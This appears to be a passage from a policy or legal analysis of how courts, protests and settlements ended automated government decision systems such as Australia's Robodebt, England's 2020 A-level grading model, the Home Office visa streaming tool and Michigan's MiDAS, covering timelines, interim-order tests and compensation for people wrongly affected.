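Johnson and colleagues also found that courts rarely made the final decision. Of the 40 algorithms whose opponents they studied, 24 had been abandoned, most by the owner's choice. Their six phases, from discovery to death, help show when a lawsuit can affect the outcome without a ruling. A lawsuit can uncover evidence during diagnosis, or force a silent agency into dialogue, long before anyone reaches a decision.

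Lawsuits also take a lot of time and money. In Idaho, the claimants' lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to get their settlement. By contrast, Oregon's human services department decided to stop using a child welfare screening tool a few weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story about it.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes and identifies six ways institutions respond to a challenge. They deny responsibility, deny or play down the harm, restrict who can challenge them, defend the algorithm, keep it secret, or make small concessions and delay. Arkansas used several of these. Officials called the care formula "much more objective" than nurses, pointed to the people whose care hours had risen, and argued that recipients had to finish the department's own appeals before going to court.

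Small concessions do the most to keep a case from reaching judgment, as when the Australian government dropped Madeleine Masterton's robodebt.

Pi and colleagues found that four of the disputes they studied, including the one over British exam grades, ended within the year because the harm was obvious, people knew who had caused it, and the institution had an alternative that didn't require it to give up much. Publicity helped in all four, but it was not enough in disputes where the institution would have had to give up something it valued.

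### What these samples can show about rates

Nobody knows how many automated systems governments run, so these studies cannot show what share of them courts stop. They also miss cases. Redden and colleagues left out the Arkansas and Idaho lawsuits, two of the best-known American cases, and their searches would probably not have found a system that an agency quietly retired.

The list is a particularly poor guide to how often lawsuits succeed, because it contains only systems that somebody paused or cancelled. Suppose people sue over 50 systems and stop eight. A list of cancelled systems would include all eight victories and hardly any of the 42 defeats, so lawsuits would appear to succeed almost every time. Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS scores in Wisconsin, for example, is missing because he lost and the courts kept using the scores.

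Johnson and colleagues included 16 algorithms that survived, but they chose cases from varied fields with plenty of public documentation, and stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new themes. Because of how they chose cases, the share of algorithms that ended (24 of 40) does not mean that a campaign has a 60% chance of success. Pi and colleagues took many of their cases from that study, so the two studies agree partly because they describe the same events. Pi and colleagues also included only cases in which someone had made specific demands, which excludes agencies that changed their minds unprompted.

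The reasons systems end are even harder to count than the cases themselves. Redden and colleagues relied on desk research for most of the 61 cases and acknowledged that they could not be certain of every factor. An agency that expects to lose in court may prefer to announce that its software was not useful enough, and a campaign group has an incentive to credit its own lawsuit.

The cases that reach a judge are not typical. Before a hearing, a government is likely to drop the systems it cares least about or can most easily replace. Judges then see the cases about systems it is most determined to keep, which may be one reason court-ordered endings look so slow.

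The samples do support the weaker conclusion that rulings directly end a minority of the systems that stop. This would probably hold even if a fair number of cases were missing. If Redden and colleagues had overlooked ten systems that courts ended, the share would rise from about five in 61 to about 15 in 71, or 21%. Lawsuits could have a much larger indirect effect, but it is hard to measure, as the exam grades show.

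### How the exam model set grades

When COVID-19 closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A-levels, which decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved in each subject and to rank the pupils. Teachers tend to be generous, so Ofqual built a statistical model to keep the results in line with earlier years.

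For a large class, the model worked in three steps:

1. It took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. It adjusted that pattern if this year's class had done better or worse in their exams at 16 than earlier classes had.
3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in rank order.

Suppose 60 pupils at a school took A-level physics over the previous three years. None got an A*, the top grade. Three got an A, 12 got a B and 24 got a C. This year's class has 20 pupils with similar earlier results, so the model allows one A, four Bs and eight Cs.

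| Rank in class | Teacher's grade | Model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A |
| 2 | A* | B |
| 3 | A | B |
| 6 | B | C |

The best pupil could not get an A*, however good her work was, because nobody at her school had got one recently. Outstanding results at 16 would have helped her only slightly, since the model used them to adjust the spread of grades for the whole class. At a school where a tenth of earlier pupils had got an A*, the top two in a class of 20 would both have got one.

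In classes of more than 15, the model used teachers' rankings but not their grades. In very small classes, where past results were a poor guide, it used the teachers' grades. This favoured private schools, which often teach A-levels in small groups. State schools with larger classes and sixth form colleges did particularly badly, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats*, an account from the claimants' side.

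Pupils received their results on 13 August 2020. ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges* reported that about 40% of the grades were lower than the ones teachers had given. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust".

### The legal letters

Someone who plans to seek judicial review in England normally first writes to the public body to explain the claim. Lawyers for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from a west London comprehensive, sent Ofqual such a letter on 14 August 2020, according to Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020). They argued that Ofqual had exceeded its powers, broken data protection law, discriminated unlawfully and made procedural errors.

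Foxglove, the technology rights group that supported Parfitt-Ford, explained that he had done well under the model himself. Ofqual therefore could not have ended his case by raising his grades, though it might have disputed his standing. A second group consisted of six pupils with lowered grades, whom John Dickens interviewed for the newspaper Schools Week. They had obvious standing, but Ofqual could have tried to settle with each of them through an appeal.

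A third letter, Greater Manchester Combined Authority's *GMCA letter to Ofqual, 17 August 2020* (2020), challenged both the design of the model and its use. It came from ten councils that work together.

The legal argument about Ofqual's powers rested on one of the regulator's objectives in law, which is to make sure that qualifications reliably indicate what a person knows and can do. A grade capped by the results of older pupils arguably doesn't do that. Lord Falconer, the opposition's chief legal spokesman, made a similar case in a letter covered by ITV News' *Ofqual algorithm used to calculate A-level results was 'unlawful', Labour claims* (2020). But under the same law, Ofqual must also keep standards consistent from year to year, which was the purpose of the model. A judge would have had to decide how much accuracy for individual pupils Ofqual could sacrifice for that consistency.

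The question never reached a judge. On 17 August, four days after the results, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that pupils would get the grades their teachers had given them.

### Why the government gave way in four days

Scottish pupils had already received results from a similar process on 4 August. It had lowered about a quarter of the teachers' grades, and after protests, Scottish ministers restored the teachers' grades on 11 August.

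Scotland's reversal came two days before the English results, so the government in London had time to follow. Instead it went ahead and promised pupils that they could appeal using their marks in mock exams. Scotland's reversal was not enough by itself to change the English policy, but it made the policy harder to defend, because English pupils were now competing for university places with Scottish pupils who had their teachers' grades.

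The main change between 13 and 17 August was that people now had actual results to complain about. Pupils protested outside the education department, rejected applicants described their cases on television, and members of the governing party joined the criticism. A petition started by Parfitt-Ford passed 250,000 signatures.

The letters arrived in the same few days as the protests, so their effects are hard to separate. According to Cornerstone Barristers, the government was less than 24 hours away from facing a claim when it gave in. That shows the lawyers were ready, but not that ministers acted because of them. Good Law Project, the campaign group behind the six pupils' challenge, credited "huge pressure" on the government and claimed a large part in it.

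The best evidence that the letters were not essential is that Scotland dropped its own process a week before England did, and Wales dropped its own on the same day as England. The letters were addressed to Ofqual, whose A-level model applied only to English pupils.

The protests were therefore probably the most important cause, helped by Scotland's example and by the alternative grades that schools had already submitted. The lawsuits may have brought the decision forward by a few days, because without a reversal the government would soon have had to defend the model in court while universities were filling their places.

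### The visa-streaming tool

The lawsuit played a clearer part in the other withdrawal. For several years the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. The ministry kept a secret list of nationalities it considered risky. According to the claimants, people from those countries were more likely to be rated red, which brought more scrutiny and a greater chance of refusal. HuffPost UK reported these claims and the ministry's denial of racial discrimination.

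The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, filed for judicial review in June 2020 with Foxglove's help. They asked the High Court to declare the Home Office's visa algorithm unlawful and suspend it until the ministry had carried out a proper review (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*).

Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers acted for the charity, set out the charity's two main arguments. The first was that treating people differently because of their nationality was direct race discrimination. The second was that the tool was irrational because it created a feedback loop. For example, officials might refuse 10% of applicants from each of two countries, and then put one country on the risk list. Staff would look harder at that country's applicants and refuse 15%. The ministry could then cite the higher refusal rate as a reason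 to keep the country on the list, although its applicants were no different from before.

On 3 August, government lawyers wrote that the ministry would stop using the tool "pending a redesign of the process", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The ministry switched the tool off on 7 August and promised to finish the redesign by 30 October.

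It is reasonable to give the lawsuit most of the credit, because there were no mass protests about visa sorting and the ministry announced its decision in a letter to the claimants' lawyers while the case was waiting for a hearing. The claimants went further and called this "the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system" in a statement published by EIN, an immigration law information service, but the lawsuit succeeded without a court ruling.

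### What claimants lose without a judgment

When a case ends without a judgment, the first loss is precedent. Eight days after the Home Office's letter, the Court of Appeal ruled for Edward Bridges against South Wales Police. Any police force could learn from that judgment what rules it needed for facial recognition, and opponents of the Metropolitan Police's cameras could build on it. The visa case produced no such judgment, so the next person to challenge a risk score based on nationality will have to argue discrimination from the beginning, against a government that has never accepted the point.

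A judgment can also set a bad precedent. Sharon Pantellerisco lost her case over Universal Credit, which made it harder for others with irregular pay cycles to sue. Claimants with a sympathetic story but a doubtful legal argument may do more good by accepting the withdrawal of a system than by pursuing a judgment.

The public can also lose information when a case ends early. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted it had a list of risky countries but chose not to name them. If the case had continued, the duty of candour would have put pressure on the ministry to explain how it chose the countries, at least to the judge. The public lost less when Ofqual withdrew its model, because the regulator had published a long technical account of it on results day.

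A withdrawal usually comes without a binding order. The Home Office promised to suspend one tool while it redesigned the process. If it had brought back something similar in November, it would not have been in contempt of court, and the charity would have had to file a new lawsuit.

But ministers can sometimes do more than a judge could. Williamson's decision replaced everyone's A-level grades at once. The High Court could have quashed the grades and ordered Ofqual to reconsider, but it would not have graded the pupils itself. They might have had no results in late August, when universities were confirming places.

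Claimants can recover some of what they lose by negotiating how a case ends. They can ask the government to put its promise in a consent order, as happened in Deanna Amato's robodebt case, or to give an undertaking, a formal promise that the court can punish the government for breaking. They can also make publication of the system's rules a condition of settling. A government is most likely to agree shortly before a hearing it expects to lose, so claimants who drop their case as soon as they receive a friendly letter may lose their best chance of getting these terms.

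## How long does a shutdown take?

England's algorithmic exam grades lasted four days. Robodebt raised debts for 1,602 days, or nearly four and a half years. Slow judges explain only a small part of that difference, because a system can run for years before anyone sues, and it can come back months after a judge has stopped it. It helps to divide a shutdown into four intervals:

- launch to filing, from the day the system starts affecting people until someone sues
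- filing to order, which ends with the first court order that halts any part of the system
- order to stop, which ends when the system no longer affects the people the order covers
- stop to restart, if the same system comes back

### Seven cases compared

Arkansas and Huduma Namba each have two rows because the courts made separate orders about different people or different parts of the system. A question mark means the date is uncertain. The Kenyan filing dates are those on the claimants' motions.

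| System | Launch | Filing | First order to halt something | Actual stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 1 July 2015 | 4 February 2019 | 27 November 2019 | 19 November 2019 | None |
| Idaho care budgets (*K.W. v. Armstrong*) | 2011? | 2011 or 2012? | Before 2016? | Before 2016? | ? |
| Arkansas, seven claimants | January 2016 | January 2017 | February 2017 | February 2017 | ? |
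| Arkansas, everyone else | January 2016 | January 2017 | 14 May 2018 | 23 May 2018? | October 2018 |
| SyRI | January 2014? | March 2018 | February 2020 | February 2020? | None |
| Huduma register | 18 February 2019 (pilot) | 14 February 2019 | 1 April 2019 | Collection continued | Not applicable |
| Huduma card | 18 November 2020 | 24 November 2020 | 14 October 2021 | By March 2022 | None |
| SAVE overhaul | May 2025 | September 2025 | 22 June 2026 | 22 June 2026? | 25 September 2026? |
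| UK exam grades | 13 August 2020 | None | None | 17 August 2020 | None |

The wait for a lawsuit varied the most. Nobody was required to tell people that SyRI had checked them, and the first claim came about four years after its legislation. Robodebt's recipients got letters, but the averaging was hard to spot, and the first important case came after 1,314 days. Kenya's interior minister announced the Huduma card in a press statement, and Katiba Institute's motion is dated six days later. The Nubian Rights Forum's motion against the register is dated four days before the pilot began. Officials who want to avoid a quick lawsuit therefore have a reason to keep a system quiet, which is a practical argument for requiring them to announce it.

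How long claimants waited after filing depended mainly on whether the court made an interim order. The seven Arkansas claimants got one in 12 days, and the Nubian Rights Forum got a partial one in 46 days. When claimants had to wait for a final judgment, it took about nine months in SAVE, 324 days in the Huduma card case, about 16 months for the statewide ban in Arkansas and nearly two years in SyRI.

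Governments usually stopped using the system soon after the court's order. Robodebt was stopped eight days before the order. In Arkansas, nine days passed between the statewide ban and the order that blocked the department's emergency rule. The interval is least certain for the Huduma card, with an uncertainty of up to five months. Kenya's Court of Appeal found in March 2022 that the government was already complying, The Standard reported, but that finding does not establish when compliance began.

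Some of these figures depend on which lawsuit we count from. The Robodebt orders came 296 days after Madeleine Masterton's claim but 174 days after Deanna Amato's. Counting from the class action would give zero days for the end of the scheme, because it ended the day that case was filed. In Arkansas, claimants had already gone to federal court in 2016 without stopping the formula, so counting from that case would make the courts look slower.

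### Why the Huduma card case took 330 days

In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), Justice Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya quashed the card's launch 330 days after the minister announced it. The claimants accounted for only six of those days, and the court proceedings took up most of the rest.

On 27 January 2021, 64 days after the date on the motion, the court told the parties to argue the case in writing. The Data Commissioner then objected that the claimants should have complained to her office first. On 8 March the court decided to deal with her objection and the main case together, and it gave judgment 220 days later. The dispute was mostly about how to read one section of a statute. The interior minister, who had announced the rollout, filed no response.

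Officials said in September 2021 that they had issued more than 10 million cards. If they issued all of them after the launch, they averaged roughly a million a month. Ngaah declined to add a ban because so much time had passed before he ruled. An interim order against new cards would have been much more useful in December 2020, when few people had one.

### Why SAVE was off for only 95 days

Judge Sooknanan cancelled the SAVE overhaul on 22 June 2026, and the Supreme Court suspended her order on 25 September, 95 days later. She refused a stay after 16 days, and the appeals court refused one 58 days after that. The government applied to the Supreme Court four days later, and the Court decided in 17 days.

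The 95 days are counted from one court order to another, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may have switched the functions off and on again on slightly different dates. The halt was much shorter in Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio, because another court ordered DHS to restore the functions for those states on 7 July, 15 days after Sooknanan's ruling.

A short halt can still have a large effect if it covers the right dates. In 2026 the 90-day limit on systematic removals of voters began on 5 August, and the halt kept most states from using the new SAVE in the six weeks before that. Those weeks had passed by the time the Supreme Court restored the system. The states lost less if the limit does not cover noncitizens, which is what Republican officials argue, according to NPR.

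### Estimating the harm before a shutdown

A simple estimate multiplies the number of people a system wrongly affects each day by the number of days until it stops:

harm = people wrongly affected per day × days until the stop

The best figures come from Australia's Robodebt scheme. Services Australia describes the class action as covering notices sent since 1 July 2015, and the government announced the end of income averaging on 19 November 2019. In the 1,602 days between those dates, the government unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people, or about 270 a day.

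| Interval | Days | People wrongly affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to filing | 1,314 | 355,000 | 82% |
| Filing to stop | 288 | 78,000 | 18% |

In Robodebt, bringing a case to court sooner would have protected more people than deciding it faster. Even a judge who stopped the scheme on the day Masterton filed could have protected only about 78,000 people. If someone had brought the same case a year earlier and it had taken just as long, about 99,000 people would have avoided a debt.

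The weak point of this estimate is its assumption of a steady daily rate. Robodebt started with a pilot and grew when the online version opened a year later, so the early days probably did less damage than the later ones. But even under the extreme assumption that nobody received an unlawful debt in the first year, the rate rises to about 350 people a day and the period before filing still accounts for 77% of the harm. Counting people also leaves out how much each one lost. Murphy found that the government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each. A fuller estimate would also include the distress of those who never paid.

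In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach wrote that the Robodebt scheme's lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017. Terry Carney made his tribunal ruling against averaging on 8 March that year, 986 days before the scheme ended. By the same method, a ruling that bound the department in every case from that date would have spared about 267,000 people at the average rate.

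The SAVE overhaul ran for about 13 months before Sooknanan cancelled it, and the lawsuit was under way for between two-thirds and three-quarters of that time. A faster court could therefore have made a real difference, but nobody can calculate how much without SAVE's error rate.

SAVE flagged about 70 people a day on average. Sooknanan refused an interim order on 17 November 2025 and gave final judgment 217 days later. Her refusal left the system running in the meantime, and at that average rate it flagged more than 15,000 people. If 10% of those flags were wrong, roughly 1,500 of the people flagged were citizens. The figure would be higher if it included citizens whose SAVE result was only a request for more information.

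### Three tests for an interim order

An interim order is the fastest way for a court to stop a system, but the claimant has to meet a test before the judge has heard the whole case. The tests in the US, England and Kenya treat harm differently.

| | US federal courts | England | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the case | Likely to succeed | Real prospect of success | Arguable, with a likelihood of success |
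| Harm | Irreparable, and likely before judgment | The harm of wrongly refusing, set against the harm of wrongly granting | Likely prejudice, or a risk that waiting makes the case pointless |
| Public interest | One of four requirements | Part of the weighing, and may count heavily | Central, together with constitutional values |

US judges also compare the harm to each side, but may never reach that step. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a claimant who fails to show irreparable harm loses even if every other factor favours an order. Judge Sooknanan therefore refused to suspend the SAVE overhaul, and did not decide how likely the claimants were to win or where the public interest lay.

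English judges have more room than American judges to balance a strong case against moderate harm. Judges in both countries can also offer an early full hearing instead of an interim order. When Sooknanan refused the interim order, she gave both sides four days to propose a faster timetable. The final judgment still took seven months, so an early hearing is a poor substitute for an interim order when a system makes decisions every day.

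Kenya's test for conservatory orders gives irreparable harm the least weight. In 2014 the country's Supreme Court held that these orders, unlike ordinary interim injunctions, do not depend on "the prospects of irreparable harm". It said judges should consider the merit of the case, the public interest and constitutional values, and keep the order in proportion to what is at stake. The Supreme Court of Kenya (2024) still followed that decision.

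In Kenya, claimants need "strong and cogent reasons" to suspend an Act of Parliament. One judge suggested that the Act must endanger "life and limb at that very moment". Another later added imminent danger to constitutional rights, which makes the test much more useful against software, because a system such as a fingerprint database may well threaten people's privacy but rarely threatens their lives.

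The High Court of Kenya applied this approach to the Huduma register in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney-General & 6 others* (2019). The judges put off the arguments about how Parliament had passed the law, because those needed a full hearing, and acted on the privacy arguments instead. The government said existing laws would protect the data, but another court had already suspended one of them, and Kenya did not yet have a data protection act. The claimants did not have to show that anyone's data had leaked.

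### Why irreparable harm is hard to prove

Some systems make errors so rarely that no individual can show they are likely to suffer one. Suppose a voter check wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000. Each voter has a 0.01% chance of being flagged, which sounds negligible. But across the 65 million voters SAVE had checked, the same error rate would produce 6,500 wrongly flagged citizens. The chance that an organisation with *n* members includes at least one of them is

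1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The chance that a group has at least one injured member reaches 50% at about 6,900 members. Even a fairly large group might therefore have no one to present to the judge, and a group that did have an injured member would still need to find that person. Focusing on a group at higher risk helps. The individual voters in the SAVE case, for example, were all naturalized citizens who believed their Social Security records were out of date.

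The claimants argued that an old record might lead DHS to give a state the wrong answer, and that the state might then cancel a registration. In November 2025, Sooknanan found that the "possibility" of harm was not enough and that the claimants had not named one person to whom this had happened. The government told her that an old Social Security record alone would only prompt a request for more information, and she had no evidence that states would cancel registrations over that. The evidence of cancelled registrations in Texas came later.

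The claimants did have troubling evidence from one Texas county, where the state had previously verified the citizenship of a quarter of the voters SAVE identified as ineligible. But Sooknanan could not tell whether SAVE or the state had made the mistakes, or whether the overhaul had caused them. To show that the overhaul was the cause, the claimants would have needed error rates from before and after it, which officials are much better placed to collect.

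Judges often regard lost money as reparable, so an interim order against Robodebt might have been hard to get under the American test, even though the scheme was plainly unlawful. The seven Arkansas claimants avoided this difficulty because a later payment could not undo going without food. Someone challenging a benefit debt would need similar evidence, perhaps of an eviction or a missed prescription. Murphy noted that many people facing Robodebt demands could hardly afford to pay, so some could probably have provided such evidence.

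Agencies can also repair a harm during the lawsuit. The two agencies behind SAVE had published their late notices by the time Sooknanan ruled, so she saw no urgent need for information. She also rejected an argument about the lost chance to comment, explaining that a court may step in before a change takes effect because officials are more likely to listen then. After the change, she reasoned, it makes no difference whether people comment now or at the end of the case. The reasoning is logical, but it protects an agency that launches without notice better than one that announces its plans and invites comments.

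Claimants who wait for firmer evidence risk being too late. In the Huduma case, the Child Welfare Society, which supported the register, complained that two of the claimants had taken more than 47 days to go to court after the president signed the law. The government said it had already installed much of the system. In the US, a claimant who moved equally fast would probably have faced the objection that nobody had been harmed yet.

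The Kenyan test deals with this problem better, because a judge can act on a serious risk. Under a similar test, Sooknanan might have let states keep using the new SAVE on condition that they did not cancel registrations because of its results. But a looser test also makes it easier to halt a system that turns out to be lawful, and people may depend on that system, as they did on Maisha Namba.

### Whether these cases are typical

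Seven well-known cases cannot show how long a typical shutdown takes, because famous cases attract experienced lawyers and press coverage and so may move faster. Johnson and colleagues found that an algorithm's owner was significantly more likely to respond promptly when the criticism was highly visible. People with a similar complaint about an obscure system in a small town might wait much longer for anyone to take it up.

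Famous cases may also be slower. A long lawsuit produces judgments, witness statements and years of news stories, while an agency that drops its software after one letter leaves few records. Johnson and colleagues preferred well-documented cases, so their sample probably favours long disputes. They found that every system that ended through the courts or other official enforcement took significantly longer than the rest. But governments that end up in court are often the most determined to keep their systems, so the comparison doesn't show that suing delayed the shutdowns.

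Measuring a shutdown from the first criticism can also be misleading, because it leaves out the time the system was already in use. Oregon decided quickly to drop its child welfare screening tool, but the pilot had already been running for four years. Pittsburgh experimented with a predictive policing program for over a year before a public report revealed it. Both responses would have seemed slower to the people the systems affected.

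The largest gap in the evidence is systems that nobody has stopped, and leaving them out makes shutdowns look faster than they are. Suppose a government launches ten systems at once. Courts end three of them, after two, three and four years, and the other seven are still running after six. The three that ended lasted three years on average, but the other seven have already lasted twice as long. Statisticians call these seven cases "censored" because their final length is unknown.

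One of the 16 surviving algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' sample was Takaful, which Jordan uses to decide who receives cash assistance. All 16 had drawn organised opposition. A system that nobody has noticed would not appear in the study, and it may have been making mistakes for longer than any of these 16.

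## What happens to decisions already made?

Shutting down a system prevents new decisions, but the debts, grades and fraud flags it has already produced remain until someone finds and undoes them. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases in August 2015, but it kept taking money from Kristen Mendyk's wages and tax refunds until July 2016. Nobody had reversed the software's 2013 and 2014 rulings against her. Similarly, switching off the new SAVE in June 2026 did not by itself restore the Texas voter registrations that officials had cancelled.

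Mendyk's case also shows why an agency may hesitate to cancel all its past decisions at once. In 2017 she admitted the fraud in a court-approved agreement and promised to pay $6,793.70, though she still said she had misreported her wages by mistake.

### How Michigan's software inferred fraud

The software was called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", according to U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). It applied fixed rules that the agency had written:

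1. MiDAS looked for conflicts between the wages employers reported and the benefits a person had claimed.
2. When it found one, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no reply came in time, it concluded that the person had deliberately misled the agency. It did the same if they chose certain answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information.
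4. It demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the person neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Failing to reply was poor evidence of fraud, because the agency often asked people about benefits that had ended long before. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013 and got her questionnaire the following May. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming anything. The agency added a penalty of $28,380 to an alleged overpayment of $7,095. The questionnaire did not warn people that the agency would treat a failure to reply as fraud, although a consultant had recommended making the form clearer.

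The wage comparison had a weakness similar to Robodebt's. Employers reported wages quarterly, but people claimed benefits weekly. The same consultant had advised the agency to average people's earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better figures.

### How many findings were wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a partial review, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) explains. The software flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965.

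A fuller review, finished in August 2017, covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. If the first 22,427 cases were among the 40,195, the reversal rate for the rest was about 74%, so the early sample somewhat overstated how often the software was wrong.

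A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The state reported that in most of these cases people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. The reversal still mattered to them, because the fraud finding brought the large penalty and sometimes a prosecution. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WXYZ, a Detroit television station.

### Bauserman and the six-month deadline

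In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit over MiDAS, agreeing to suspend collection based on the automated findings and to review those findings. Two years later, the state had refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). About 500 others had not claimed their money, and the governor asked the public to help find them.

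The refunds did not cover what people had lost while they were without the money. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes foreclosed homes, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and people who were still failing credit checks. People needed a different lawsuit to get compensation for losses like these.

In December 2014, the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman. He objected in time, but it took his tax refund before dealing with his objection. He sued in September 2015. Three weeks later, the agency declared its findings against him void, and it later returned his money. A claim for one refund might have ended there, as Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt case did, but Bauserman's case continued because he was seeking damages on behalf of everyone in his position.

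The first dispute was about time limits. Claimants had to act within six months, and an appeals court ruled in 2017 that Bauserman and the two men who had joined him were too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months started when the agency first took a claimant's property. This saved the claims of Bauserman and one of the other men, but not the third man's.

The state then argued that it did not owe damages for violating its own constitution. Four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). They reasoned that a right means little if nobody can enforce it, and that the claimants had no other adequate remedy. Justice David Viviano dissented, writing that only the legislature may create a right to damages, though courts can order the government to stop violating the constitution. Under his approach, a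 judge could have halted MiDAS but could not have awarded damages to the people it had already harmed.

The two sides announced a $20 million settlement on 20 October 2022, and the Court of Claims approved it on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The approval came more than eight years after Bauserman sued. By Carr's figures, about 3,000 people shared the money, or roughly one in 13 of the 40,000 people MiDAS had wrongly accused. They received an average of about $6,700 each, before any legal fees.

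MIRS reported in *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) that the judge congratulated the lawyers on winning full compensation or better for everyone they could represent within the Supreme Court's limits. The six-month deadline probably excluded many of the people they could not represent. A short deadline is especially harsh when software causes the harm, because people can lose money long before anyone discovers that the system is at fault.

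### What each Robodebt payment covered

Australia compensated far more people, but it also took years. On 29 May 2020, six months after the government stopped relying solely on averaged income, it announced refunds of more than A$720 million, as InDaily Queensland's *Government to dump robo-debt, refund $720 million, says minister* (2020) reported. The total later rose to about A$751 million, everything the government had collected on the unlawful debts. The government also cancelled roughly A$1 billion it had demanded but never collected.

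The class action settlement, approved in June 2021, added A$112 million. The government had already paid most of the refunds by then, so Murphy treated the remaining claim as mainly one for interest on the money it had held. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, about A$263 was left for each of the 394,000 people who qualified. About 52,000 people who had received an unlawful demand but never paid it got nothing.

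Murphy had seen little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knowingly or recklessly broke the law and foresaw or recklessly ignored the likely harm. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the Federal Court of Australia approved the deal in June 2026.

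| Payment | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds announced in 2020 | About A$751 million | Money people had paid towards unlawful debts |
| Settlement approved in 2021 | A$112 million | Mainly interest, plus legal costs |
| Settlement agreed in 2025 | Up to A$548.5 million | A$475 million in compensation, the rest for legal and administrative costs |

The new settlement compensates people for the harm the debts caused. People can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss if the government took money they did not owe. Others with an unlawful debt can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

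People had to register for this money, which they had not needed to do in 2021. About 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Even if all of them had an unlawful debt, they would be only 29% of the 433,000 people who had one. One group member objected that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

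The lawyers running the settlement expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On that schedule, some people would be paid more than eight years after robodebt ended.

### Correcting and deleting copies

Cancelling a debt in an agency's database does not cancel it everywhere else. Cahoo learned the full amount that Michigan was demanding from her credit report. The Australian government used private debt collectors to pursue Robodebts. A bank or a collector may act on an old entry for years unless someone tells it that the debt was wrong. An agency therefore needs a record of where it sent each decision, so that it can send the correction to the same places. EU data protection law generally requires an organisation that corrects or erases someone's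 data to tell everyone it sent the data to.

Deleting all of a system's data can destroy the evidence people need to get their money back. Michigan's reviewers had to go through cases up to four years old. The new Robodebt settlement relies on government records to sort people by type of debt. If a court had ordered the government to delete those records in November 2019, many people would have struggled to prove what they had paid.

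A judge can ban any further use of the data immediately and set a later date for deletion, so that people have time to file claims first. The order should also specify which data it covers. The Hague court rejected a request to destroy all SyRI data because it was too general. A request limited to the risk reports and any copies held by other agencies might have had a better chance.

### What the exam model left behind in Bangladesh

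Some effects are harder to reverse than a debt. British exam boards also offer A-levels abroad, and in 2020 they used statistical adjustments there too, then withdrew the adjustments after protests. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), by Upol Ehsan, Ranjit Singh and colleagues, examines what happened next in Bangladesh, based on 47 interviews and more than a year of contact with the people affected.

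"The Algorithmic Imprint" found that withdrawing the exam-grading algorithm had not returned people to where they were before. The paper uses the term "algorithmic imprint" for the effects that remained in the institutions around the exams, in people's relationships and in individual lives. For example, the replacement grades relied on estimates that teachers had prepared for the statistical process, so its inputs continued to affect students after the exam boards had dropped the calculation.

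Interviews are a good way to discover effects that nobody thought to count, but 47 interviews in one country cannot show how common those effects were. The algorithm's effects are also hard to separate from the pandemic's, because cancelled exams would have caused distress and disrupted university plans under any grading method. A comparison with students whose exams were cancelled but who were graded without an algorithm would have helped.

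### Who does the work when the software is off

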